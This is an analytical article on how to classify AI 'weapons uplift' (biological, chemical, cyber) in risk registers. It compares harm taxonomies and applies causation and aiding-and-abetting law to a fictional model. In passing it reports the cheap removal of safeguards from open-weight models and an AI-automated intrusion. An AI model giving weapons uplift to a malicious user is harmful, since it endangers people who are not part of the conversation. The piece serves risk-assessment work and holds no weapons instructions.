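# Weapons uplift: classifying AI harm that is done through a malicious user

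## What weapons uplift is and who is involved

Weapons uplift is the increase in a person's ability to build or use a weapon that comes from the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The term applies mainly to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents, and to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. AI companies test for uplift before they release a model. In 2025, several of the largest companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review for governments of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

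Weapons uplift is awkward to record in a risk register, which is an organisation's list of risks with the category, evidence, estimate and owner of each. An assessor adding an entry normally starts with who suffers the harm and how. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the patient is harmed by following it. But when the risk is that a model might help someone make a weapon, nobody in the conversation is harmed, and the user gets what he asked for. The people who may die have never used the model and do not appear in its output. Whether they die depends on what the user does next and on what he could have done without the model.

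### The path from developer to victim

The path from the model to the injury has seven links:

1. A developer trains a model and decides how to make it available.
2. The model has capabilities that bear on weapons, usually alongside many that do not.
3. The model produces an output in response to a request, such as an explanation, a plan or a piece of code.
4. A malicious user receives the output and decides to act on it.
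5. That user obtains whatever materials the weapon needs and does the remaining work, physical or digital.
6. The user, or someone working with the user, carries out an attack.
7. Victims suffer injury, death or loss.

Most of the effort needed to cause harm comes after the model has given its output. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, notes more generally that harm to public safety often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. The risk also depends on the attacker's motives and resources and on society's defences, and controls on physical materials may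 affect it more than the model's capabilities do. An attacker may also already have better tools than the model.

How a developer releases a model determines when its control ends. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can train it to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, watch for signs of misuse and close accounts. Its control over an answer ends when the answer reaches the user, between links 3 and 4, though it can still withhold later ones. With an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters anyone may download, control ends at link 1, on the day of release. Guerra's team tested several such models and found them about as capable as the leading hosted ones. Removing the safeguards was easy and cheap. An entry in a register should therefore state how the developer releases the model, since a developer can do much more to prevent misuse of a hosted model than of an equally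 capable open-weight one.

Other people can still stop an attack at a later stage. Guerra's team proposes four layers of defense against a pandemic-scale attack: limiting access to information, limiting access to materials, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack and tracing its source. The developer's measures fall mostly in the first. Companies that sell the materials, public-health agencies and governments are responsible for much of the rest.

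### The people on the path

A *user* is the person who gives the model instructions and receives its output, such as a student who asks a chatbot to explain a textbook chapter. A *subject* is a person whom the system depicts, describes, classifies or decides about. A job applicant is a subject when a screening program ranks her CV, even if she never learns that the program exists. A *malicious user* is a user who intends to harm others, such as a swindler who has a chatbot write letters in a bank's name. The *victim* is the person ultimately harmed, such as a pensioner who believes one of those letters and loses her savings.

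One person can fill two of these roles. The patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice is both user and victim, and the applicant whom a biased program rejects is both subject and victim. In weapons cases the victim is usually neither user nor subject, which is also true of the pensioner. Weapons cases differ from the pensioner's in that the possible injury is larger and, for biological and chemical weapons at least, a great deal of difficult work lies between the output and the attack.

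The malicious user is also an *intervening actor*, a person whose free choice comes between an earlier contribution and the injury. For example, when a car dealer sells a car to someone who then deliberately runs a person over, the driver is the intervening actor.

The phrase "third party" has two senses here. For the developer, the third party is the misuser, an outsider using its product. In a conversation between user and model, the third party is the victim. Anthropic uses both senses in its published constitution for its Claude models. It treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that come about through "the free actions of a third party", meaning the misuser. Elsewhere it weighs the wellbeing of third parties, meaning the people a misuser might injure, against what users want. Each sense is clear in context, but a register entry of a dozen words may not give enough context to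 show whether "third-party harm" means harm by an outsider or harm to one. An assessor can avoid this ambiguity by writing "malicious user" or "victim".

More formal schemes are also unclear about who counts as an outsider. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions, one of which is reach. A risk has internalised reach if its consequences fall mainly on those directly involved in the chain of activity, and externalised reach if they spill over onto others. Chin codes both cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as internalised, which seems hard to defend unless the victims of an attack count as directly involved in it.

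### Harm, hazard, risk and uplift

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that AI researchers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the fields these words came from distinguish them. The differences matter for weapons uplift because the evidence usually concerns one of the three while the register requires another.

*Harm* is an injury or loss that someone suffers, such as a broken hip. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as a wet floor, whether or not harm follows. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering to advanced AI, places the hazardous event, an event that can cause harm, between the two. Definitions of a hazard vary. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines it as an event or activity, which would make the attack the hazard. Chin instead treats the model's capability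 as the hazard, the release of a weapon as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence, because the capability also has good uses and may never lead to harm. Chin's arrangement suits a developer's register better because the capability is the part of the path that a developer can test.

*Capability* is what a model can do when tested, apart from who uses it and why. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. This result measures capability, not how many people would misuse the model or how far they would get.

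*Uplift* is the improvement in a person's ability to do a task with the model, compared with a stated *baseline*, the tools and help that the assessor assumes the person has without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = performance of the person with the model ÷ performance of the person without it

A value of 1 means no uplift. In an invented example, if 10 of 100 novices complete a harmless practice task with a search engine and 30 of 100 complete it when they also have the model, U is 3. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues flag that result for the closest scrutiny, because the model has made possible something the person could not do without it. The ratio does not show how many people gain the ability. A rise from 1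 to 3 in every 1,000 also gives a U of 3, though it adds far fewer capable people than a rise from 10 to 30 in every 100.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model or release adds beyond the baseline risk. It depends on uplift, which concerns what a person can do, and also on how many people would try and what would stop them. A model may give a novice a large uplift over a search engine but add little marginal risk if an equally helpful model is already free to download. The U.S. AI Safety Institute applies its guidelines only to marginal risk.

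Knowledge and tools are *dual use* when they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The laboratory help that worries a biosecurity analyst is also useful to someone developing a vaccine, and a program that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. A *threshold* is a stated level of capability or uplift at which a developer must add safeguards. Crossing one does not establish that anyone has been harmed or will be.

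### How biological, chemical and cyber weapons differ

An assessor cannot carry the same assumptions from one type of weapon to another. The main differences are these:

| | Biological | Chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for materials | Biological material and laboratory equipment | Toxic chemicals and equipment | Little beyond computers and network access |
| Past incidents | Few | Several times as many as biological | Frequent |
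| Worst case | A pandemic | Mass casualties around the place of release | Failure of critical infrastructure |
| Work the model can do alone | Mostly planning and advice | Mostly planning and advice | Much of an attack |

The main reason to doubt uplift in biology and chemistry is that making these weapons takes materials and physical work. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues expect equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures to keep stopping novices. But Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the models in a 2025 trial often gave novices wrong advice,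 so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. A cyberattack can avoid the physical barrier because it can take place entirely on computers.

Counts of past incidents depend heavily on what the compilers include. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* lists 565 events from 1990 to 2020, of which 434 involved chemical agents and 123 biological ones, with some events in both groups. That is about three and a half chemical events for every biological one. In narrower counts of terrorism, the ratio is more than ten to one. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* has 353 chemical incidents, while *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019. Sources also disagree about deaths. The chemical terrorism study attributes 7 of its 44 deaths to the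 Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, while Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives 14 for the same attack.

Biological attacks have been rare and mostly small. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes about one incident a year, with deaths in the tens at most, and notes that many recorded events were hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties. According to Transformer, the numbers are small because few people have both the skill and the desire to commit such an attack. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If a model supplies the skill, it removes one of the reasons attacks have been rare and small, so the past record is not a reliable guide to future attacks.

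The worst cases differ by type of weapon. The scenarios that the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests to developers include the release of a transmissible biological agent that could start a pandemic, and the release of a chemical or non-transmissible agent over a crowded place. The harm from a pandemic can grow after the attacker has stopped, while a chemical release harms only the people it reaches. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the target. Chin notes that cyber risks do not usually count as catastrophic, though they could extend to critical infrastructure and supply chains. Cyberattacks can also cause physical damage. Stuxnet, a malicious program from 2010, reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant.

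The types also differ in how much the model can do by itself. Bengio and colleagues describe an intrusion, reported by an AI developer in November 2025, in which the attacker used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort and people stepped in only at critical decisions. As of February 2026, they knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. In biology, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence, as of October 2026, that an AI agent had started a weapons project, obtained materials or released a pathogen on its own. For now, an assessor of cyber risk has to consider a model that does most of the task, while an assessor of biological risk mainly considers one that advises a person. That difference may narrow, since AI agents can already operate some laboratory equipment.

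### Two entries for one model

M is a fictional model that its developer offers as a hosted service. Testing has produced two findings, and the assessor has to enter both in the register.

The biological entry begins as "M may help a novice with a biological weapon". The malicious user is one person without laboratory training. M could explain things and help when his work goes wrong, but he would still have to obtain materials, do the physical work and carry out the attack. The victims would be strangers to him and to M. So far the evidence consists of tests of M's capability, and nobody has observed a novice using that capability.

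The cyber entry begins as "M may help a criminal group with cyberattacks". This group already breaks into companies' networks and demands money, and M might speed up that work or take over much of it. The victims would include the companies and people who depend on them, such as patients whose hospital can no longer open its records. Since M runs on the developer's servers, the developer might notice the requests and close the group's accounts.

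In both entries the fields for category, baseline and estimate are still empty.

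## Testing weapons uplift against existing harm categories

An assessor would normally fill in the category field of M's biological entry with a heading from a published taxonomy, which is a list of harms or risks sorted into groups. Some taxonomies sort by the injury people suffer, others by who caused it and why, and others by what the AI system did. "M may help a novice with a biological weapon" fits a category in nearly all of them, but each of those categories leaves out something the assessor needs to know.

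### Categories based on the injury

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed how computing researchers describe the harms of algorithms. From 172 articles and frameworks they drew five themes:

- *Representational harms*: a system reinforces stereotyped or demeaning beliefs about social groups.
- *Allocative harms*: a system withholds jobs, housing, loans or other resources from groups that are already disadvantaged.
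- *Quality-of-service harms*: a system works worse for some groups, as when speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black speakers.
- *Interpersonal harms*: technology damages relations between people or communities, through harassment, loss of privacy or injury to health.
- *Social system or societal harms*: a system has bad effects on society at large, such as disinformation, unemployment or environmental damage.

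The nearest rows for the biological entry are both under interpersonal harms. One is "inciting or enabling offline violence", part of a group called technology-facilitated violence, which Shelby and colleagues define as cases in which features of a technology enable people to use it for harassment and violence. The definition covers a malicious user well enough, but the examples are mostly stalking, online abuse and control by a partner. In one, a woman's air conditioning kept failing as she drove, and the car company's customer support found that a second person was connected to her car through its app. In cases like this the abuser has chosen his victim and often knows her, whereas someone who releases a pathogen has no relationship with most of the people it infects.

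The other row, "physical harms", describes the injury correctly, but it would also include a passenger hurt in a self-driving car crash. If weapons uplift were filed there, readers would learn that people may get hurt but not how.

The societal theme suits the scale of a pandemic better. Shelby and colleagues describe societal harms as often indirect and downstream, which is also true of M's contribution. But they mean effects that accumulate through widespread use, whereas a biological attack is one deliberate act. They do mention under this theme that algorithmic systems may "be used as weapons of war", but that refers to systems that are themselves weapons, and M would only help someone make one.

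Shelby and colleagues expect harms to overlap, and they warn that any taxonomy can draw attention away from the harms it omits. They do not insist on one row per case, so the assessor could enter violence, physical harm and a societal effect together. That entry would describe the injury and its scale fairly well, but it would not show whether M makes the attack any more likely.

### Categories based on intent and cause

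Other schemes start with the person who does the harm. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, lists 21 risks in six areas. One area, malicious uses, covers people who intentionally use a model to cause harm. The risks in this area share the user's purpose, but the injuries vary widely. The area includes both a student who passes off a model's text as his own in an exam and someone who builds a weapon.

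Weapons appear there in a single item, on generating computer code for "cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use". Its example is a request for a program to break into the computers of the Panama Canal Authority, and the only weapons it discusses are autonomous ones, which such code might help to run. The item does not cover biology, probably because of its date more than any judgement about biological risk. Weidinger and colleagues finished the work in summer 2021 and left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed version, narrowed the item to cyber security threats, so an assessor working from it would find no item on weapons under malicious uses.

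Both versions label the item "anticipated". The 2022 paper defines an anticipated risk as one that has not yet been observed but is likely enough to merit attention, and an observed risk as one "already evidenced" in language models. This distinction is useful for a register, but it differs from the distinction between hazard and harm. Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed between 2021 and 2022. As evidence, Weidinger and colleagues cited a student's demonstration and a finding that people could not tell a model's fake news from a human's. By that standard, a good result on a laboratory troubleshooting test might be enough to make biological uplift an observed risk, even if nobody had been hurt. An assessor who uses the label should also state what was observed.

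The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosts a much larger collection. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 777 risks from 43 earlier documents and classified each one by its causes. Their causal taxonomy has three parts:

- *Entity*: whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the risk.
- *Intent*: whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
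- *Timing*: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment of the model.

Each part also has an "other" option for unclear cases. M's biological entry is coded as human, intentional and post-deployment, as are a fraudulent email and a faked sexual image. The coding does not record the person harmed, a gap that *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) also points out. "Post-deployment" is also too broad to help much, because it covers everything from M's answer to the attack, which might come years later.

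The entity part also allows only one cause, but weapons uplift has two contributors, the user and the AI. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, so the same danger could count as human-caused in a document about terrorists and AI-caused in a document about dangerous models. Overall, they coded 51% of the risks as caused by AI and 34% as caused by humans. Those figures describe how people write about AI risk, so an assessor should not read them as shares of responsibility.

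Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked from real cases. She identified six ways in which AI leads to harm by studying more than 200 incidents, and then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three involve an intention to harm:

- *Harm by design*: the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose.
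- *AI misuse*: a user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions.
- *Attacks on AI systems*: an attacker makes the system misbehave or stop working.

The other three are unintentional:

- *AI failures*: the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results.
- *Failures of human oversight*: the people supervising the system do not catch or correct its mistakes.
- *Integration harm*: a working system does damage because it is used in the wrong setting.

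The biological entry is plainly misuse, since only the user intends harm. This classification is more helpful than the MIT coding because it separates M from a system built to injure people, and so shows whose behaviour a safeguard has to change. But Hoffmann counts something as AI harm only if there is a direct link between the system's behaviour and the injury. Her examples of misuse include state-sponsored hackers who used ChatGPT to deceive their targets, so another person's choice does not by itself break the link. It is much less clear whether the link is still direct after months of laboratory work by someone who also had textbooks. Hoffmann advises developers testing for misuse to measure a model's marginal utility over existing ways of doing the task, but her misuse category does not include that comparison.

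### Two places for one risk

Some taxonomies list weapons twice, once for what the model provides and once for what the user does with it. For example, an appendix to *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) lists "dissemination of dangerous information" under information and safety harms, with the example of a model explaining how to create a new biohazard. Under malicious use, it lists "security threats", which include help with cyberattacks and weapon development. It marks both examples as hypothetical.

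The MIT repository's second classification, a domain taxonomy that sorts risks by hazard and harm, has a similar split. One subdomain, under malicious actors, covers cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm. Another, under failures and limitations of AI systems, covers AI with dangerous capabilities, including the ability to develop weapons. In the 2024 edition, 54% of the documents discussed the malicious-actor subdomain and 20% discussed the capability one. The repository has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (Slattery, 2026, *The AI risk repository*).

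The split is reasonable, because a model can reveal something dangerous to a person who means no harm, and a person can misuse a model without learning any secrets. In a register, though, it would put the tests of M's capability under one heading and any reports of suspicious users under the other. A manager who looked up only one heading would see half the evidence, and one who looked up both might count the same risk twice.

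The category for dangerous information comes closer than "misuse" to accounting for what the user could have done without the model. In their 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues worried that a model could make information accessible "that would otherwise be inaccessible" because the user lacked the data or the tools to search for it. This is a loose comparison with a baseline, and it applies only to information. A novice might gain more from help when his work goes wrong, and that help need not include anything secret.

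### Weapons in the incident record

All these schemes can include harms that have never happened. Li and colleagues studied which harms had been reported, who suffered them and how they came about. They used 499 incidents involving generative AI from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository. Two researchers recorded each incident's type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. They practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. If a report did not show whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst case they could imagine.

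Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, about 40%, making it the most common of the 14 failures identified. Most of these cases involved deepfakes, AI-made images or recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did or said. Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system. The largest group of harms, mainly impersonation and lost rights over a person's work or likeness, appeared 178 times, and the victim was someone other than the user in all but one case.

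An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, found nearly the reverse. It covered 639 incidents involving AI of every kind. The vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system, and most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because a separate study of speech generators also found that most harm fell on people other than the user. But some of the difference may come from the coding, since Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the reports, while Li and colleagues read theirs themselves.

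It is not unusual for generative AI to harm someone outside the conversation, so existing categories would cover weapons uplift if that were the only difficulty in classifying it.

Weapons hardly appear in the data. Li and colleagues recorded 11 cyberattacks and nine instances of physical harm: five deaths, two bodily injuries, one case of self-harm and one of property damage. None of their 41 types of harm is specific to biological or chemical weapons, so an attack with either would presumably count as loss of life.

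The risk could be large despite these small numbers. Both collections record events, and there may be none to record until someone attempts an attack. They also depend on what becomes public. Li and colleagues expect sensational and familiar subjects such as deepfakes to be over-represented, and problems that companies find during development and testing to be under-represented, partly because companies have no duty to publish them. Much of the evidence on biological uplift comes from such tests. The reports also usually cannot establish that the AI system caused the harm. Li and colleagues call their analysis strictly correlative, which seriously limits its use for measuring how much a model added to what an attacker could already do.

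Their worst-case rule would also work badly for weapons. They illustrate it with a chatbot that persuaded a user to have a dog put down. They coded this as though the decision had been wrong, so the worst case was the loss of a dog. If coders applied the same rule to a chatbot that had answered a suspicious question about a pathogen, they might have to record mass death because of one answer.

Hoffmann finds that, to date, the risk of harm has correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, because many incidents involved simple systems built for one purpose. This is a fair reading of past incidents, but it gives little guidance on an attack that has not yet happened and might require a very capable model.

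### Comparison with a deepfake

Suppose a student uploads a photograph of a classmate to an app and asks for a nude picture of her. As in the case of the novice with the weapon, the user is malicious and the victim has never used the system. The table shows which harm categories each case fits.

| Scheme | Sexual deepfake | Biological entry |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Technology-facilitated violence | Enabling offline violence; physical harms |
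| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | Violation of personal integrity, with a real example | Dangerous information; security threats, both with hypothetical examples |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Weapons and mass harm; dangerous capabilities |
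| Hoffmann | Harm by design if the app exists for this purpose, otherwise misuse | Misuse |
| Li and colleagues | Malicious use causing sexualization | Malicious use causing loss of life, once an attack has occurred |

The deepfake is easier to classify because the victim is the subject of the picture, so anyone who sees it and knows her can tell who has been wronged. The student also has no weapon to build, since making the picture already violates his classmate and sharing it makes the harm worse. There are many precedents too, with Hoffmann counting dozens of incidents involving sexual deepfakes in the AI Incident Database alone.

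The baseline also matters less. This app has injured her even if another might have produced much the same picture, and the assessor can record that injury without knowing anything about the other app. Alternatives matter only when someone asks how many such pictures a ban on this app would prevent. With M's biological entry, the assessor has to consider alternatives from the start, because there is no injury to record and the whole concern is that M might make one more likely.

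Some deepfakes are harder to classify because their victims don't appear in them. When criminals fake an executive's voice to get money from his company, the company bears the loss. In 2023, an AI-made picture of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a brief fall in the US stock market, and nobody could have told from the picture which investors would lose money. An unseen victim is therefore not enough to distinguish weapons uplift from deepfakes. In both cases, however, the loss came soon after the output, and people could trace the loss back to it.

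### The features that cause the misfit

The biological entry is hard to place because it combines four features. Nobody can identify the victims in advance. Another person has to choose to attack and then carry out the attack. The model's contribution depends on what that person could have done without it. There are few or no past cases to learn from.

Existing taxonomies deal with each of these separately. Shelby and colleagues and the DeepMind reports both include environmental damage. It often has no identifiable victim, but an assessor can measure a model's energy use without knowing who will suffer from the emissions. Fraud depends on another person's choice, but the people who lose money can report it. Disinformation has a baseline problem because people can write it without a model. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues noted a prediction that hiring people would remain cheaper than using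 a model, and researchers can check that by comparing costs. Some harms, such as excessive trust in a new kind of assistant, have no history, but an experiment with volunteers can give an early indication.

In each example the assessor can fall back on some other source of evidence. The biological entry combines all four features, which removes most of those sources. No victim can complain before the attack. Researchers can give volunteers a harmless laboratory task, but they cannot ethically recruit people who want to commit mass murder and observe how many carry out an attack. There are too few past cases for their frequency to be of much use. Even after a real attack, investigators might find M's answers on the attacker's computer and still not know whether he would have succeeded without them. A harm category also cannot determine how far M would then be responsible, which is a question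 for law and ethics.

The problem is milder for M's cyber entry. A user may name the target, as in the request about the Panama Canal Authority. Companies notice intrusions and sometimes report them, so there are past cases, including the 11 that Li and colleagues coded. A reader would therefore learn most of what he needs from a heading such as "misuse: cyberattack", but not how much M adds to the abilities of a criminal group that was breaking into networks before M existed.

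### Adding context to the categories

Many researchers would reply that none of this requires a new kind of category. Those who use sociotechnical analysis, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it, already assume that context determines whether a capability leads to harm. If a taxonomy leaves out the attacker or the other means available to him, the assessor can add a dimension for them.

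Weidinger and colleagues offered a worked version of this idea in 2023. They proposed to evaluate AI systems at three layers:

- *Capability*: what the system and its technical parts do when tested by themselves, for example whether a model makes false statements.
- *Human interaction*: what happens when people use the system, which depends on who they are and what they want, for example whether readers believe the false statements.
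- *Systemic impact*: what the system does to society, the economy or the natural environment, for example whether people lose trust in public information.

Weidinger and colleagues use dangerous biological information as one of their examples. At the capability layer, evaluators would test whether a model can produce it. At the human interaction layer, they might estimate how likely people are to follow dangerous instructions by accident, or measure how difficult it is to use the model maliciously. At the systemic layer, they would model how a biohazard created with the information could spread. Weidinger and colleagues say the approach can cover both the harms already seen in AI systems and the extreme risks that a largely separate group of researchers has studied.

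This framework resolves much of the difficulty. The systemic layer can represent victims whom nobody can identify, because a model of how a disease spreads does not need the names of the people who will catch it. The human interaction layer can include a malicious user. Friction measures how hard the task would be for that user, not whether they would attempt it, but an assessor could add a dimension for the number and motives of likely attackers. Forecasts and simulations can partly replace past cases. When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2023, evaluations beyond the capability layer were rare, and they found too few for information and safety harms in particular. This shortage of studies is not a flaw in the framework itself.

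Extra dimensions do make a taxonomy harder to use. Shelby and colleagues kept their main categories few so that people with little knowledge of the subject could use the taxonomy. More detail also doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Chin's seven dimensions did not prevent a doubtful coding of CBRN attacks.

The baseline is harder to add than the rest. Measuring friction can't replace it, because novices can meet more friction on a task where M helps them more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices need 10 hours for a harmless practice task whether they use M or a search engine. They meet little friction, but M gives them no uplift. On a second task they meet more friction and need 40 hours with M, but they would need 80 without it. An evaluator who measured only friction would worry about the first task instead of the second.

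The remedy is to also test a group without the model, which the framework allows. At the human interaction layer, Weidinger and colleagues mention comparing the results of AI-assisted programming with those of people working together. The reply is therefore right that sociotechnical analysis can describe weapons uplift. This does not show that the existing categories already do so, because picking "security threats" or "misuse" from a list involves no comparison.

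A baseline also differs from the other dimensions because the assessor chooses it. The user's intent, the type of injury and the number of people exposed are facts about the case, even when they are hard to find out. Two assessors could agree on every fact about M and still record different amounts of uplift if one compared it with a search engine and the other with a rival company's free model. A baseline field in the register would show which comparison each assessor used, but they would still have to decide which one to use.

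## Deciding what the model contributed when another person does the harm

Suppose the novice in M's biological entry carries out an attack, and investigators find M's answers on his computer. They could ask whether M contributed to the deaths, whether its developer is to blame, and where the risk belonged in the register. These questions can have different answers. If a pupil uses what he learned in a locksmith's evening class to burgle a house, the class contributed to the burglary, though few people would blame the locksmith. The college that hosts the class could list burglary by former pupils among its risks whether or not it blamed the locksmith.

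Lawyers and moral philosophers have long argued about contributions to harm that someone else freely chooses to do. They are mostly interested in blame, so an assessor has to pick out the parts of their work that help describe the contribution.

### Causation in negligence law

A person who sues for negligence must usually show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused their injury by breaching it. Courts in the United States and other common-law countries split causation into two requirements. The first, the *but-for test*, is met if the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a burglar could not have opened a door without a locksmith's lessons, the lessons are a but-for cause of the burglary. This test alone would include causes as remote as the burglar's birth, so courts also require *proximate cause*, a connection between conduct and injury that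 is close enough to justify liability.

The but-for test resembles uplift, since both compare what happens with the model and without it. But uplift describes a group of people before any attack, while a court has to decide about one attacker afterwards. With some assumptions, the assessor can get from one to the other. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 novices complete a practice task without M and 30 complete it with M, so that U is 3. If M never causes anyone to fail who would have succeeded alone, 20 of the 30 successes depended on M. The chance that any one of the 30 needed M is

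(U − 1) ÷ U = 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%

Civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than false, which here requires a U above 2. With a U of 1.5, the chance that the claim is true is only about 33%. Some American courts have reasoned this way about toxic chemicals when the plaintiff might have fallen ill without the exposure. The formula is only a rough guide to a real attacker, who may be more patient or more skilled than the volunteers and faces a harder task. But it shows that M could make many more people capable of an attack while its part in any single attack remained unproven.

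Neither calculation takes account of the attacker's decision to attack. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts and ordinary speakers trace a harm back to a free, deliberate and informed act and normally stop there. On their account, the burglar caused the loss, and the locksmith only gave him an opportunity. They accepted that a person can be liable for providing an opportunity if he had a duty to guard against its misuse. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable for a theft because he went out and left his client's front door unlocked.

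American law gives more weight to foreseeability. The second edition of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, treats a third person's deliberate crime as a superseding cause. This ends the earlier party's liability unless he should have realised that he was creating an opportunity for such a crime. The crime also doesn't end his liability if its likelihood was what made his conduct negligent. Under the third edition, liability depends on whether the injury resulted from one of the risks that made the conduct negligent.

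This matters for M because weapons safeguards exist to prevent weapons misuse. If a court found that the developer had negligently left them out, the user's free choice would be a weak defence. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the developer had a duty and failed to meet it, and that M made a difference.

In the register, the user's choice counts as a step on the path to harm. It makes an attack less likely than capability alone would suggest, because most people who could attack never try, but it does not cancel M's help. An assessor who wrote "no contribution, since the user decides" would be confusing liability with causation.

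### Aiding and abetting

A company can also be liable for aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. Showing that the harm was foreseeable is not enough. Two recent decisions set a high standard for proving aiding and abetting against companies that sell to the general public.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that allows suits against anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that ISIS used the platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, that recommendation algorithms showed ISIS material to interested users, and that the companies knew this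 and removed too little of the material.

The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It used a test from an earlier appeals case with three elements:

- the person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury;
- the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in something unlawful;
- the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself.

The family had met the first two but failed on the last. Nobody alleged that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms or that the companies had given it special treatment. The complaint was mainly about inaction, and the Court found no duty to expel customers who misuse a communications service. It also noted that the family's theory would make the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere. The justices weighed knowledge and assistance together, so that less of one required more of the other.

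On the same day, in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court sent back a nearly identical suit over the 2015 Paris attacks. It did not decide how far Section 230, a federal law the appeals court had used to bar most of those claims, protects a platform that recommends other people's content.

In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that traffickers bought in the United States and delivered to drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits over the criminal misuse of guns by third parties, but it makes an exception when a manufacturer knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers had aided dealers' illegal sales. A federal appeals court agreed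 and also found proximate cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the case.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision, again unanimously. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale or named the dealers involved. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and by Mexico's own account the manufacturers treated rogue dealers like any others. Failing to police the dealers was inaction, as in the Twitter case. Mexico also complained of designs that appealed to the cartels, but those guns appealed to many lawful buyers too. Because the Court found no aiding and abetting, it did not decide the question of proximate cause.

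They contrasted both cases with one from 1943, in which the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy, Direct Sales. The average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but the pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, which is at least 300 times as much morphine. It had also used discounts and high-pressure selling to encourage him to buy more, and it carried on after the authorities warned that doctors were using the company to break the law.

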